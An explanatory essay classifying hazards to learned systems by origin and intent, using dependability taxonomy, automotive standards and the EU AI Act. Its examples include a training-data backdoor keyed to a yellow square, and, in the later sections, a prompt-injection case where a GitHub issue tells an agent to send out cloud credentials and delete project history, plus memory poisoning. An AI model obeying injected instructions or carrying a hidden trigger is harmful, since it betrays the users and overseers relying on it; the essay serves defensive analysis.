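# Classifying hazards to learned systems by origin and intent

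## The two questions and the four classes of hazard

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from a model trained on data. Examples include pedestrian detectors in cars, speech recognisers and chat assistants. Engineers usually train a model because nobody knows how to write the rules by hand, which also makes it hard to list in advance everything that could go wrong. One way to classify the hazards, the events and conditions that can lead the system to do harm, is to ask two questions about the cause of each: did it arise inside or outside the system, and did anyone mean to make the system misbehave? The answers give four classes.

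Suppose a car's camera system fails to report a stop sign, and the car drives through the junction. The failure could have at least four different causes.

Someone may have stuck tape on the sign in a pattern chosen to fool the detector, which would be an external and intentional cause. In a report on such attacks, Harvard's Belfer Center puts the cost of the tape at $1.50 and warns that a sign which looks slightly vandalised to a person can register as a green light in the software.

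Snow might instead cover half the sign, and the training pictures were taken in dry weather. The cause is still external, but nobody intended it.

The detector can also fail in an ordinary scene. In this case, the sign was clean, the light was good, and the training data contained thousands of signs like it. The detector found the sign in one frame and missed it in the next, although the two frames differed only by a little camera noise. The cause is a weakness in the model itself that nobody introduced on purpose.

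In the last case, someone who prepared the training data added pictures that taught the model to ignore stop signs whenever a yellow square is in view. The detector works well for months, then misses a stop sign when a yellow square appears. Hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on is called a backdoor, and it is an internal, intentional hazard.

| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
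| **External** | Spoofing; adversarial attacks | Out-of-distribution inputs |
| **Internal** | Backdoors and other behaviour hidden in the system on purpose | Inconsistent behaviour; lack of robustness |

Spoofing means feeding the system a signal or message disguised as coming from a genuine source or person, such as a fake satellite signal that puts the car on the wrong street. An adversarial attack uses an input that someone chose or altered to make the model err, like the taped sign. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are unlike those in the training data. Inconsistent behaviour means different outputs for inputs that are identical, or that the system ought to treat alike.

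Short lists of hazards often omit the internal intentional class. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys the threats that a camera or other sensing model meets during use: errors on ordinary inputs, objects of an unknown category, shifts in the data, and adversarial inputs. It also names some threats from the development stage, including wrong labels and inadequate testing. Neither list includes sabotage of the model from within. That scope is reasonable for a survey of monitoring during use, but a reader who treats the lists as a complete inventory will miss this class of hazard.

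### Faults, errors, failures and hazards

All four stories end with the same wrong output. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines the car industry's standard for functional safety, makes the general point that a fault in a trained component can only raise its error rate, so every such fault leads to one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. An investigator therefore can't identify the class of hazard from the output alone and has to trace the output back to its cause.

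Dependability engineers, who study when people can justifiably trust a computer system, have standard terms for the steps from cause to failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. At the junction, the failure is the car not stopping, and the error is a list of detected objects with no stop sign in it. The fault is whatever produced that list, whether the tape, the snow, the weakness or the backdoor.

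The wording "adjudged or hypothesized" is apt because causes have causes of their own, and someone has to decide where to stop tracing them. Whether something counts as a fault, an error or a failure also depends on what counts as the system, so anyone using the table has to draw the system boundary first. If the system is the whole car, a missing entry in the object list is an error. If it is the detector alone, the missing entry is already a failure, and it reaches the braking controller as an external fault.

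Faults don't always do damage. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, as the backdoor was for months, and an error can disappear before it matters. The detector may recover the sign in the next frame, or the car may have a map with the stop signs marked on it.

Machine-learning researchers use "error" in a different sense, which causes confusion in mixed teams. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group of aviation, rail and car engineers, adopts the dependability meaning and uses footnotes to mark the passages where the other one applies. In learning theory, an error is a distance between functions. Estimation error, for example, is the gap between the best function obtainable from the training set and the best one the chosen type of model could represent. It exists because a training set is only a sample. A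 dependability engineer would be more likely to call that gap a fault, since it is in the model and causes wrong states later.

"Hazard" also has a wide and a narrow meaning. The table uses the wide one, as does *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda that counts attackers and deceivers among its hazards. Safety engineers often keep the word for a dangerous state of the system, such as a car entering a junction without right of way, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* applies it to failures that may cause harm. In the narrow sense, the tape is the cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. Two teams that want to merge their hazard lists should first agree on which meaning to use, because a list of causes will not match a list of dangerous states.

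That leaves robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working correctly when its inputs or conditions change. Avizienis and colleagues define it as dependability with respect to external faults. Delseny and colleagues distinguish robustness to data unlike the training data, to attacks, and to ordinary implementation problems. Under either account, lack of robustness fits slightly awkwardly in the internal row, because the weakness is inside the system but usually takes something outside to expose it. Avizienis and colleagues call an internal fault that lets an external one do harm a vulnerability. The tape and the weakness it exposes are two faults behind a single accident, and a careful analyst records both.

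### Two viewpoints out of eight

Both questions appear in the 2004 taxonomy, where they are part of a much larger scheme for computer faults in general. The scheme has eight viewpoints with two values each. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of conference slides, lay them out in a chart:

| Viewpoint | Values | Kept in the four-class table? |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation or occurrence | Development / operational | No |
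| System boundaries | Internal / external | Yes |
| Phenomenological cause | Natural / human-made | No |
| Dimension | Hardware / software | No |
| Objective | Malicious / non-malicious | Yes |
| Intent | Deliberate / non-deliberate | No |
| Capability | Accidental / incompetence | No |
| Persistence | Permanent / transient | No |

Despite its name, the "intentional" column in the four-class table corresponds to the objective viewpoint. An engineer who knowingly trains on low-resolution pictures to save money acts deliberately but without malice, so the resulting fault goes in the unintentional column.

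Eight viewpoints with two values each would give 256 combinations, but most of them make no sense. Natural faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays, involve no objective, intent or capability, so those three viewpoints don't apply to them. Malicious faults are deliberate by definition, so the intent and capability viewpoints don't distinguish between them. Avizienis and colleagues identify 31 likely combinations and acknowledge that there may be others.

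The chart numbers its 31 kinds of fault, so we can count how many fall in each cell of the smaller table. It classes natural faults as non-malicious. The external row therefore has 4 malicious kinds and 14 non-malicious ones, and the internal row has 2 and 11. One of the two internal malicious kinds is in software and the other is in hardware, and the examples include Trojan horses, logic bombs and trapdoors. Short lists leave the internal malicious cell blank, but it already had well-known examples in 2004, before anyone worried about backdoors in neural networks used in cars.

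These figures count kinds and don't measure how often each kind occurs. The slides take frequencies from a 2003 survey by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, in which 81% of faults were non-malicious and 19% malicious. Because the survey is more than twenty years old and covered conventional information systems, there is little reason to expect the same split for a learned system today.

What does the smaller table lose? Six viewpoints, and two of them hurt.

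The more serious loss is the phase of life in which the fault arises. A batch of mislabelled training pictures and an image sensor that wears out after three years are both internal and unintentional, assuming the sensor is inside the boundary. Good checks before release can find the bad labels, but not wear that hasn't happened yet. Attacks also differ in phase. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists both the poisoning of training data and adversarial examples during use as adversarial threats, but defenders have to watch for them at different times. Avizienis and colleagues treat maintenance as a form of development, so retraining or otherwise updating a model that is already in service can introduce development faults again.

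Persistence is the other one. *Threats to dependability*, a set of university course slides built on the taxonomy, pairs temporary faults with simple remedies such as trying again, and permanent faults with a spare component. If half a second of glare hid the stop sign, the model may recognize it in the next frame. If the fault is in the weights of a deterministic model, running the same picture through it again gives the same wrong answer.

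Dropping the distinction between hardware and software does less harm, provided someone else is handling hardware faults. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) leaves faults in the computer that runs the model to existing standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, and concentrates on the model. An analyst who does the same should check that someone has actually applied those standards. The simplest way to restore phase and persistence is to add one word for each next to every hazard in the table.

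### Evidence, tests and defences

Sorting hazards into classes is useful because nobody can list every fault, but people can work out which protections suit each class. The course slides give the conventional protections, which are shielding, cooling and better materials for natural hardware faults, and rigorous development and testing for human-made ones. For learned systems, each of the two questions affects the choice of protections differently.

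Intention changes what counts as evidence. Suppose a detector fails on one obstacle in a thousand. Delseny and colleagues show how to turn that figure into something a safety engineer can use:

failures per hour = obstacles per hour × probability of failure per obstacle

In a city with one obstacle a minute, that gives 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 failures per hour. On a country road with one obstacle an hour, it gives 0.001, so the same model is sixty times as dangerous per hour of driving in the city. The calculation assumes that the road has the same mix of obstacles as the test data, and Delseny and colleagues regard the link between the two as an open problem. Snow already weakens that assumption. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that accuracy on held-out data, the usual measure, assumes that the training and deployment distributions are identical.

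The assumption no longer holds when there is an attacker. Whoever buys the tape chooses the junction and the pattern, and can push the probability of failure at that junction towards one while barely changing the average over all junctions. The useful evidence is therefore not an average failure rate but the results of people trying to break the system, with a stated budget and stated knowledge of how it works. This is why *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* calls for red-teaming, meaning staged attacks by a friendly team. Attackers also require different defences. Ferreira and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to fool general-purpose monitors and want dedicated ones. Organisations often divide the work by intent too, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, describes safety as limiting unacceptable physical risk and security as protecting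 against deliberate compromise.

Some schemes, such as *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), sort hazards by intention alone. This leaves out origin, which determines where to look. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe that disturbances can enter a model only through data, yet most faults have no recognisable counterpart in the data. A monitor that inspects incoming pictures can flag the snow, but it can't flag an error the model makes on an ordinary picture. Dario and colleagues therefore use separate monitors for operating conditions, for inputs unlike the training data, and for the model's internal states and outputs.

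A backdoor can also escape ordinary testing, since a test set with no yellow squares will never trigger it. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as records of who supplied the training data and who could change the model. The need for such evidence is more pressing with software agents, which use tools to act on a user's behalf. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) separates internal from external threats and counts agents that break policy, intentionally or not, among the internal ones. It warns that the agent under suspicion may also be the component that has to report what happened.

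Hazards in the same class can need different defences. Fog and an overturned truck are both external and unintentional, and both may be missing from the training data. Software that cleans up the image can help with fog, but not with the truck, because the camera already shows the truck clearly and the difficulty is that the training data had no trucks in that position.

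## Deciding whether a cause is internal or external

An analyst can determine the origin of a hazard in three steps: draw the system boundary, name the cause, and decide which side of the boundary the cause arose on. The last step is usually easy, so when two analysts label the same hazard differently, a good first check is whether they drew different boundaries or named different causes.

Avizienis and colleagues define the boundary as the "common frontier between the system and its environment". In their account, the environment of a system in use includes administrators, users, intruders, other systems that supply services, and infrastructure such as power and satellite positioning. An analyst can draw the boundary quickly by marking each item on that list "in" or "out". Some designs have no natural boundary between components. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)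 surveys models that predict the consequences of actions, and notes that the border between prediction and control blurs when one model does both. If the two jobs share weights, the analyst has to draw the boundary around the whole model.

Whether a cause is classified as internal or external can depend on how far back the analyst traces it. Avizienis and colleagues estimate in their conference slides how often different non-malicious faults cause failures. For computer systems such as back-end servers, they attribute about 60% of failures to development faults and about 20% to people's interactions with the system. For larger systems such as airliners and telephone networks, they attribute only 15–20% to development faults and 40–50% to human interaction. They add in a footnote that root analysis can often trace the interaction failures back to development faults. If a confusing display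 leads an operator to make a mistake, the recorded cause is external if the analyst stops at the mistake and internal if the analyst continues to the display. A workable rule is to stop at the cause the team intends to prevent or withstand, and to write down that choice.

### Camera noise with three boundaries

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian because the picture was noisy, and an engineer traces the noise to an ageing image sensor. If the system boundary includes only the model, the cause is external, since the model received a bad picture. If the boundary includes the whole perception unit, meaning the camera and the model together, or the whole vehicle, then the sensor is part of the system and the cause is internal.

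With other sources of noise, the label changes at a different point or not at all:

| Source of the noise | Model alone | Perception unit | Whole vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing image sensor | External | Internal | Internal |
| Interference from the car's own motor | External | External | Internal |
| Interference from a transmitter beside the road | External | External | External |

Researchers also draw the line between internal and external causes in different places. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) groups device faults with other "input-side disruptions", which is what they are relative to the model. Dario and colleagues add artificial fog and noise to pictures of runways. They describe fog as an external factor and noise as a hardware issue, which fits a system boundary that includes the camera.

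The motor is the easiest source to overlook. *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (2022), a review of methods that analyse safety using a model of the system, divides external causes by how they reach a component. Some arrive through an intended input that has gone wrong, such as the detector's noisy picture. Others, such as electromagnetic interference, come from a component that should have no contact with the affected one. An analyst who looks for external causes only by checking the list of inputs will miss the second kind, which the review finds has been studied less.

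The analyst should usually draw the boundary around whatever the readers of the classification can change. A model developer can't replace the sensor but can train on noisy pictures. A camera maker can fit a better sensor, and a car maker can move the motor cable. If a company needs a list for each of them, it should keep the lists separate, because the ageing sensor is external in the model developer's list and internal in the other two, so adding up the totals would make no sense.

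The choice also matters for compliance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, into two sets of questions for companies that use language models in hiring, one about external errors and the other about errors within the system. Both sets cover whether the company has tested against such errors, how it detects them during use and what it does next. A company can't answer either set until it decides whether, say, a language model it rents is part of its system.

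### Attacks, unfamiliar inputs and the weaknesses they expose

The same noise may defeat one detector and leave another unaffected. A rule from Avizienis and colleagues explains the difference: an external fault can cause an error only if the system already contains a vulnerability. They call the vulnerability "necessary" in their basic definitions, but in their later discussion of interaction faults they write that such faults "usually" need one.

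The strong version is nearly true by definition. Avizienis and colleagues compare an intrusion to a physical fault that exploits a lack of shielding, so a missing protection can count as a vulnerability. By that standard, a camera crushed by a falling rock was vulnerable because it had no rock-proof housing. The weaker version is more useful because it lets an analyst record only weaknesses that somebody could reasonably have removed.

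For learned systems, the rule means that an attack or an out-of-distribution input is paired with a weakness inside the system. The tape on the stop sign works because the detector's output depends too much on small patches of the sign. The snow does harm because the training pictures included none, and Dario and colleagues likewise connect fragility on unfamiliar inputs with training data that covers only part of the operating conditions. Sometimes the weakness is in another part of the system, outside the model. If the specification rules out driving in snow, failing there is not a fault in the model, and the weakness is that the car had no safeguard against relying on the model in those conditions.

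An attack is an event, as is the arrival of an unfamiliar input, while lack of robustness is a lasting property of the system. Someone can peel off the tape used to fool a detector, but the detector's weakness has been there since training and remains after the tape is gone.

That property needs a fuller description than "not robust". *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of robustness in the AI Act, argues that the word means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances it should withstand. A video filter that protects children should let through very little harmful material, even if it also blocks some good videos. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms. The same noise could leave one of these measures unchanged and make the other much worse. A useful entry for the stop-sign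 detector would read "misses more signs when tape covers up to 5% of the face".

An accident can involve both an attack and a lack of robustness, so the two can't serve as mutually exclusive classes of accidents. Suppose a team reviews 100 accidents and finds 10 attacks, 30 unfamiliar inputs and 60 failures on ordinary inputs. If it files each accident only once, it reports 60 cases of internal weakness, even though by the vulnerability rule a weakness played a part in all 100. The overlap disappears when the team sorts faults instead, because the tape is plainly external and the weakness plainly internal. The team should therefore classify the faults and link each accident to all the faults behind it.

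Sorting errors by the input alone doesn't separate internal causes from external ones. Dario and colleagues sort errors this way for monitoring, and they name adversarial attacks as a known source of in-distribution errors, meaning errors on inputs that resemble the training data. This puts attacks in the same category as ordinary weaknesses. The researchers also warn that an anomaly in the model's internal features may come from a strange input or from the model's misreading of a normal one. An investigator who knows only that the features were anomalous can't tell what caused the failure, and needs to check the input separately.

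### Recording both halves

Car engineers already keep paired records of this sort. ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) explains that, under the standard, a triggering condition leads to unintended behaviour because of a functional insufficiency or foreseeable misuse.

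*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) uses the example of a car passing parked vehicles. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in an area that the car can't see. The functional insufficiency is that the car can't correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. Nobody can keep hidden pedestrians off the streets, so both proposed remedies address the insufficiency. The specification of the car's world model should include hidden areas, and the engineers should define how the car must behave near them.

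A trigger is only a trigger for a particular system. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) makes this explicit in its test for simulated scenes. A scene counts as a triggering condition if, at any moment between the start of the run and its end at time T, the autonomous system (AS) violates a safety constraint:

g(AS) < 0

The scene file and the scores from the run together form a record that others can reproduce. Because the test depends on how the system behaves, a cluttered passage may be a trigger for one robot and harmless to another. A team that replaces its model should therefore test the old triggers again.

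Using the words "trigger" and "weakness" also avoids a dispute over the word "fault". *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) follows the car standards, under which a perception module can miss an object without any hardware or software fault. Avizienis and colleagues would call the insufficiency behind that miss a fault. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that the meanings of "error", "fault" and "failure" vary between standards, and adopts definitions in which a fault is the manifestation of an error. This reverses the order used in the dependability literature.

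With both halves written out, the four cases at the junction look like this when the boundary runs around the model:

| Case | Trigger | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Taped sign | Tape in a chosen pattern (external, intentional) | Answer depends on small patches of the sign (internal, unintentional) |
| Snow | Snow over half the sign (external, unintentional) | No snow in the training pictures (internal, unintentional) |
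| Clean sign in good light | Ordinary camera noise (external, unintentional) | Tiny changes in the picture reverse the answer (internal, unintentional) |
| Yellow square | A yellow square in view (external, intentional or accidental) | Backdoor (internal, intentional) |

A team that needs a single label for a summary can label the hazard by its trigger if the trigger is hostile or unlike the training data, and by the weakness otherwise. This gives the same four labels as the original table. The shortcut fails if the person who planted the backdoor also holds up the yellow square, because the label would then cover only the square. In that case, the team should list both the backdoor and the square.

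### Robustness and fault tolerance

Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, discuss a proposal to use "robustness" for resistance to external disturbances and "fault tolerance" for resistance to internal faults. There is some support for this distinction in ISO documents. A draft of ISO/IEC 25059, on the quality of AI systems, lists the two as separate parts of reliability, and another ISO document describes fault tolerance as the ability to keep operating when faults occur within the system.

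Hardware researchers made a similar distinction earlier. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) calls it "a common misunderstanding" to confuse fault tolerance with robustness to noisy inputs. It defines a fault-tolerant network as one that still meets its specification when a connection breaks or a neuron gives inaccurate outputs. The researchers simulate such damage by setting weights to zero, then measure how far performance drops. A robustness test would disturb the inputs instead of the network.

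Wang and colleagues report two objections to the proposal. Barmer and colleagues associate robustness with errors in the model, which are internal because they come from the algorithm and the training process. Zhang and colleagues define robustness as the difference in correctness between a disturbed and an undisturbed system, and allow the disturbance to be in the data, the learning program or the software framework. The survey calls for more research and suggests treating data as a component of the system, so that the quality of training data falls under fault tolerance and changes in the data met during use fall under robustness.

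The first objection is strong because engineers already use "lack of robustness" for a weakness inside the model. The moving boundary adds another difficulty. A test with noise from an ageing sensor would measure both the robustness of the model and the fault tolerance of the perception unit, with the same pictures and the same score. In the 2004 taxonomy, robustness is a quality of the system and fault tolerance is a means of avoiding failures when faults are present, whatever their origin, so the terms aren't opposites.

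Sources use "fault" and "robustness" inconsistently. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) ties fault tolerance to internal faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "fault robustness" for an agent's ability to carry on when an outside service times out or returns a malformed reply. The AI Act, as Tamponi and colleagues describe it, requires resilience to "errors, faults and inconsistencies" but doesn't define robustness precisely. A reader therefore can't tell from either word whether a disturbance came from inside or outside the system, so a report should state both the disturbance and the system boundary.

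### Causes that cross the boundary

A mislabelled training picture starts outside the system, in the labeller's files, but by the time the car is on the road, the picture matters only through its effect on the model's weights. The 2004 taxonomy classes every development fault as internal, even though people and tools in the development environment introduce it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* similarly lists the training set, the network topology and the learning algorithm as places where faults specific to machine learning occur. This convention suits a system in use, because it is too late to keep the bad picture out, and it applies equally to deliberately poisoned data. A team that audits the training process may prefer to draw the boundary around that process, so that data from a supplier is external and the team can inspect it on delivery.

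If a system keeps learning after release, an input that arrives as an external cause can become an internal one within minutes, once an update has absorbed it. For this case, the recruitment questions cover which inputs the system learns from and how the company stops low-quality outputs from feeding later learning. The hazard record should include the date of the update, because blocking the input after that date no longer removes the problem.

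The same difficulty arises with any text an AI agent reads. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who asks an agent to summarise recent issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One issue contains hidden instructions to send the developer's cloud credentials elsewhere and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's privileges, so the logs show only tool calls that look legitimate. The trigger is external, because an outsider wrote the text, but the system also has at least two internal weaknesses. The agent treats text it reads as instructions, and it has more access than the task requires. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, describe the first weakness as a blurred boundary between data and instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes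 a related problem with tools, whose outputs return to the planning stage as if they were authoritative even though they are the least trusted source.

*ElephantAgent* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's stored state, draws the boundary between internal and external around whatever the agent uses as authoritative context for its decisions, including its memory. A test log is outside this boundary, but its contents move inside when the agent reads the log through a tool, because they then become part of the session record. The same is true of retrieved documents. Chen and colleagues point out that many tools are now services that independent parties write and distribute, which is a good reason to treat a tool as external even when the agent can't work without it.

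Memory is harder to classify. Suppose the hidden instructions tell the agent to save a note for future sessions. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a poisoned memory can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, and that filtering the current prompt can't repair the harm because it is already in stored state. The 2004 taxonomy has no obvious class for the note, because the only internal faults it includes from the operational phase are natural hardware faults such as wear. On a strict reading, the attack is the fault and the note is an undetected error it left. In practice, it is better to list the note as an internal hazard and record the attack as its origin, since someone has to find and delete the note even if the attacker never returns.

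Faults in a model from another company may be internal or external, depending on where the model runs. If the buyer installs a copy in its own product, the model is an off-the-shelf component and its faults are internal. Avizienis and colleagues caution that such components may contain unknown faults and come with incomplete or incorrect specifications. If the buyer sends requests to a model on the supplier's computers, the supplier is a provider in the environment and a wrong answer is an external fault. The supplier may also be able to change the model without the buyer's involvement, so test results can go out of date without the buyer noticing.

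A buyer who classifies the model as external still needs to plan for its mistakes. Avizienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and they measure one system's trust in another by the extent to which it lacks ways to tolerate the other's failures. By that measure, a company that rents a model and has no plan for its wrong answers is trusting the supplier completely, even if nobody there decided to.

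## Deciding whether a cause is intentional

Two analysts can describe a person's behavior correctly and still disagree about whether the cause was intentional, because "intentional" can refer to the act or to the harm. Suppose a delivery company forbids its drivers to use automated driving in snow. A driver with parcels left near the end of a shift uses it anyway, and the car misses a stop sign. One analyst labels the cause "intentional" because the driver knowingly broke the rule, while another labels it "unintentional" because the driver wanted the car to stop.

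Avizienis and colleagues keep the two apart. Their intent viewpoint concerns the act. A fault is non-deliberate if it comes from a mistake, meaning an action the person didn't mean to take, and deliberate if it comes from a bad decision. Their objective viewpoint concerns the purpose, and a fault is malicious only if someone had a harmful aim in introducing it. The column in the four-class table follows the objective:

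| What the person did | Intent | Objective | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on automated driving in snow by brushing against a button | Non-deliberate | Non-malicious | Unintentional |
| Switched it on in snow to finish a round | Deliberate | Non-malicious | Unintentional |
| Taped a sign so that cars would miss it | Deliberate by definition | Malicious | Intentional |

Faults like the delivery driver's need a separate search. According to Avizienis and colleagues, operators introduce them when they improvise in an unforeseen situation, or when they break a procedure without realising the damage this could cause. Developers introduce them through trade-offs made to preserve performance, make the system easier to use or save money. Often nobody recognises the decision as a fault until the system fails. But the person usually remembers making it and had a reason, so an analyst can find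 many of these faults by asking drivers which rules they break and why. Asking works less well for mistakes, which people don't notice, and hardly at all for attacks.

Avizienis and colleagues recount that a 1992 book introduced a class of "intentional malicious faults", and that later work added "intentional nonmalicious faults". Papers from that period can mislead readers, because a fault they call "intentional" may be only a decision to save money.

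### Whose intention, and to do what

In the four-class table, a cause is intentional if at least one person behind it wanted the system to go wrong. If an attacker sends a technician a fake software update and the technician installs it in good faith, the cause is intentional. If someone covers a stop sign with band stickers without thinking about detectors, the cause is unintentional, even though they altered the sign on purpose. Only people's intentions count here, and intentions ascribed to the AI itself are a separate problem.

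A cause isn't intentional just because a related cause is. Avizienis and colleagues classify an exploit, a script that takes advantage of a weakness in software, as malicious. The weakness is typically a programmer's oversight, which they classify as non-malicious and non-deliberate. Likewise, an attack on a badly trained detector doesn't make the bad training intentional.

A person's job title doesn't determine whether the harm they cause is intentional. Avizienis and colleagues count corrupt insiders among a system's intruders, and point out that operators and administrators can attempt intrusions by exceeding their rights. A tester who attacks the system on request also wants it to fail. The test is not a hazard, but any weakness it finds belongs with an entry in the intentional column, because a hostile person could find it too.

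Users who provoke errors for fun are harder to classify. Avizienis and colleagues describe the aim behind a malicious fault as harming the system in one passage, and as a malicious aim to alter how the system functions in another. A teenager who holds up a homemade stop sign to see a car brake for nothing may mean no harm, but does want the car to make a mistake. It is best to call this intentional because, unlike a natural cause such as snow, the teenager is looking for an input that works and will look for another if the car maker blocks the first, as an attacker would.

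*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine shop in the company's office. Employees talked the model into steep discounts, and it failed to recognise that they were exploiting its pricing. When the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a later version, the machine lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Some people may have wanted a cheaper drink, and others may have wanted to see how far the machine would go. Asking for a discount is ordinary commerce, so the first group belongs in the unintentional column even if the machine gave away too much. The second group belongs in the intentional column, although their messages could be identical to the first group's.

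### When only the input is visible

A team that lists hazards before release can enter "customer haggles" and "customer tries to break the pricing" as two hazards and plan for both without guessing at motives. An investigator looking into an incident has to infer the motive from one message in a log or one photograph of a sign.

The fact that an input fooled the system is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose that one marked stop sign in a hundred carries an attacker's pattern, that such patterns fool the detector 90% of the time, and that ordinary graffiti fools it 2% of the time. Among 10,000 marked signs, the 100 with an attacker's pattern produce 90 failures and the other 9,900 produce 198. The share of failures due to attacks is therefore

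90 / (90 + 198) ≈ 31%

In this example, an investigator who blamed an attacker for every failure at a marked sign would be wrong more than two times out of three. Other evidence can make an attack more likely, such as the same pattern at three junctions or earlier photographs that show somebody adjusting the tape until it worked. Repetition isn't conclusive, because graffiti writers also repeat their marks.

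If the evidence doesn't show whether a cause was intentional, it is better to record "unknown" than to guess. Avizienis and colleagues say that it may take a board of inquiry or a court to decide whether a harmful mistake came from incompetence, and malice is no easier to establish. An engineering team can't wait for a verdict, so it should treat an unknown cause as both accidental and intentional. It should estimate how often the input would arise by accident and ask what somebody could do with it on purpose. The second question matters even if the incident was innocent, because anyone who reads about it can copy it.

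### What the answer changes

Engineers can estimate how often accidents will happen, though not always from the same kind of data. Khlaaf explains that hardware parts fail at random, which lets engineers measure the mean time between failures. Software fails systematically, so the same conditions trigger the same defect until someone changes the design. Khlaaf therefore rejects methods built on random failures for software and machine-learning models. A team can still count how often the conditions occur. If snow covers the signs on twelve days a year and the detector misses covered signs, the team can use weather records to estimate how often the detector will fail, as long as winters stay similar.

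Attackers respond to improvements in the detector, whereas snow doesn't. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give this response as one reason why nobody can guarantee complete protection even against a known type of attack. If engineers retrain the detector on snowy pictures, it should miss fewer signs next winter, but retraining it on the known tape pattern gives the attacker a reason to look for another.

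The frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. Five years without a recorded attack may mean that the system is hard to attack, that nobody has tried, or that nobody noticed the attacks. Attacks could become more frequent within a week if someone published a pattern that fools the system. Even a complete record of past attacks could understate the danger, because an attacker chooses a disturbance for its effect rather than at random.

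Security engineers often estimate how difficult an attack would be. One method in ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment it requires. Putting tape on a stop sign so that a learned system misreads it takes almost no equipment. Finding a pattern that works may take expertise, but others can then copy it from a photograph.

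Sometimes a team decides that it needn't defend against attacks. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) includes a safety argument for a track detector that divides lack of robustness into adversarial attacks and natural variation, such as sensor noise. The paper excludes robustness against attacks as not relevant to this use, based on a risk analysis of how likely anyone was to craft adversarial examples. That leaves robustness to the adverse conditions in the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is specified to work.

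Such a decision can be reasonable. Tamponi and colleagues note that protection against attacks is crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. The track detector's argument does need approval from a team with expertise in safety, AI and the domain. It is odd that the list omits security, since the team must judge what an attacker might do. The decision should also have a review date, because a new attack tool or motive can undermine it even if the detector stays the same.

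### Safety and security

Many people use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attacks. Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević write that safety and security engineering developed separately, and that malfunctions were the primary concern until the growing risk of intentional harm required more attention to security.

Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its environment, and security means preventing agents or conditions in the environment, often hostile ones, from harming the system. On this definition, the taped stop sign involves both, because someone outside the car disrupts its detector and the car then endangers people around it.

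Some security failures involve no attacker. Avizienis and colleagues define security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and confidentiality as the absence of unauthorised disclosure. An employee who accidentally uploads recordings of pedestrians to a public folder has therefore breached confidentiality. "Safety" and "security" are useful names for teams or properties of a system, but this overlap makes them poor headings for the table's two columns.

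### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides its requirements by intention. Paragraph 4 of the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones.

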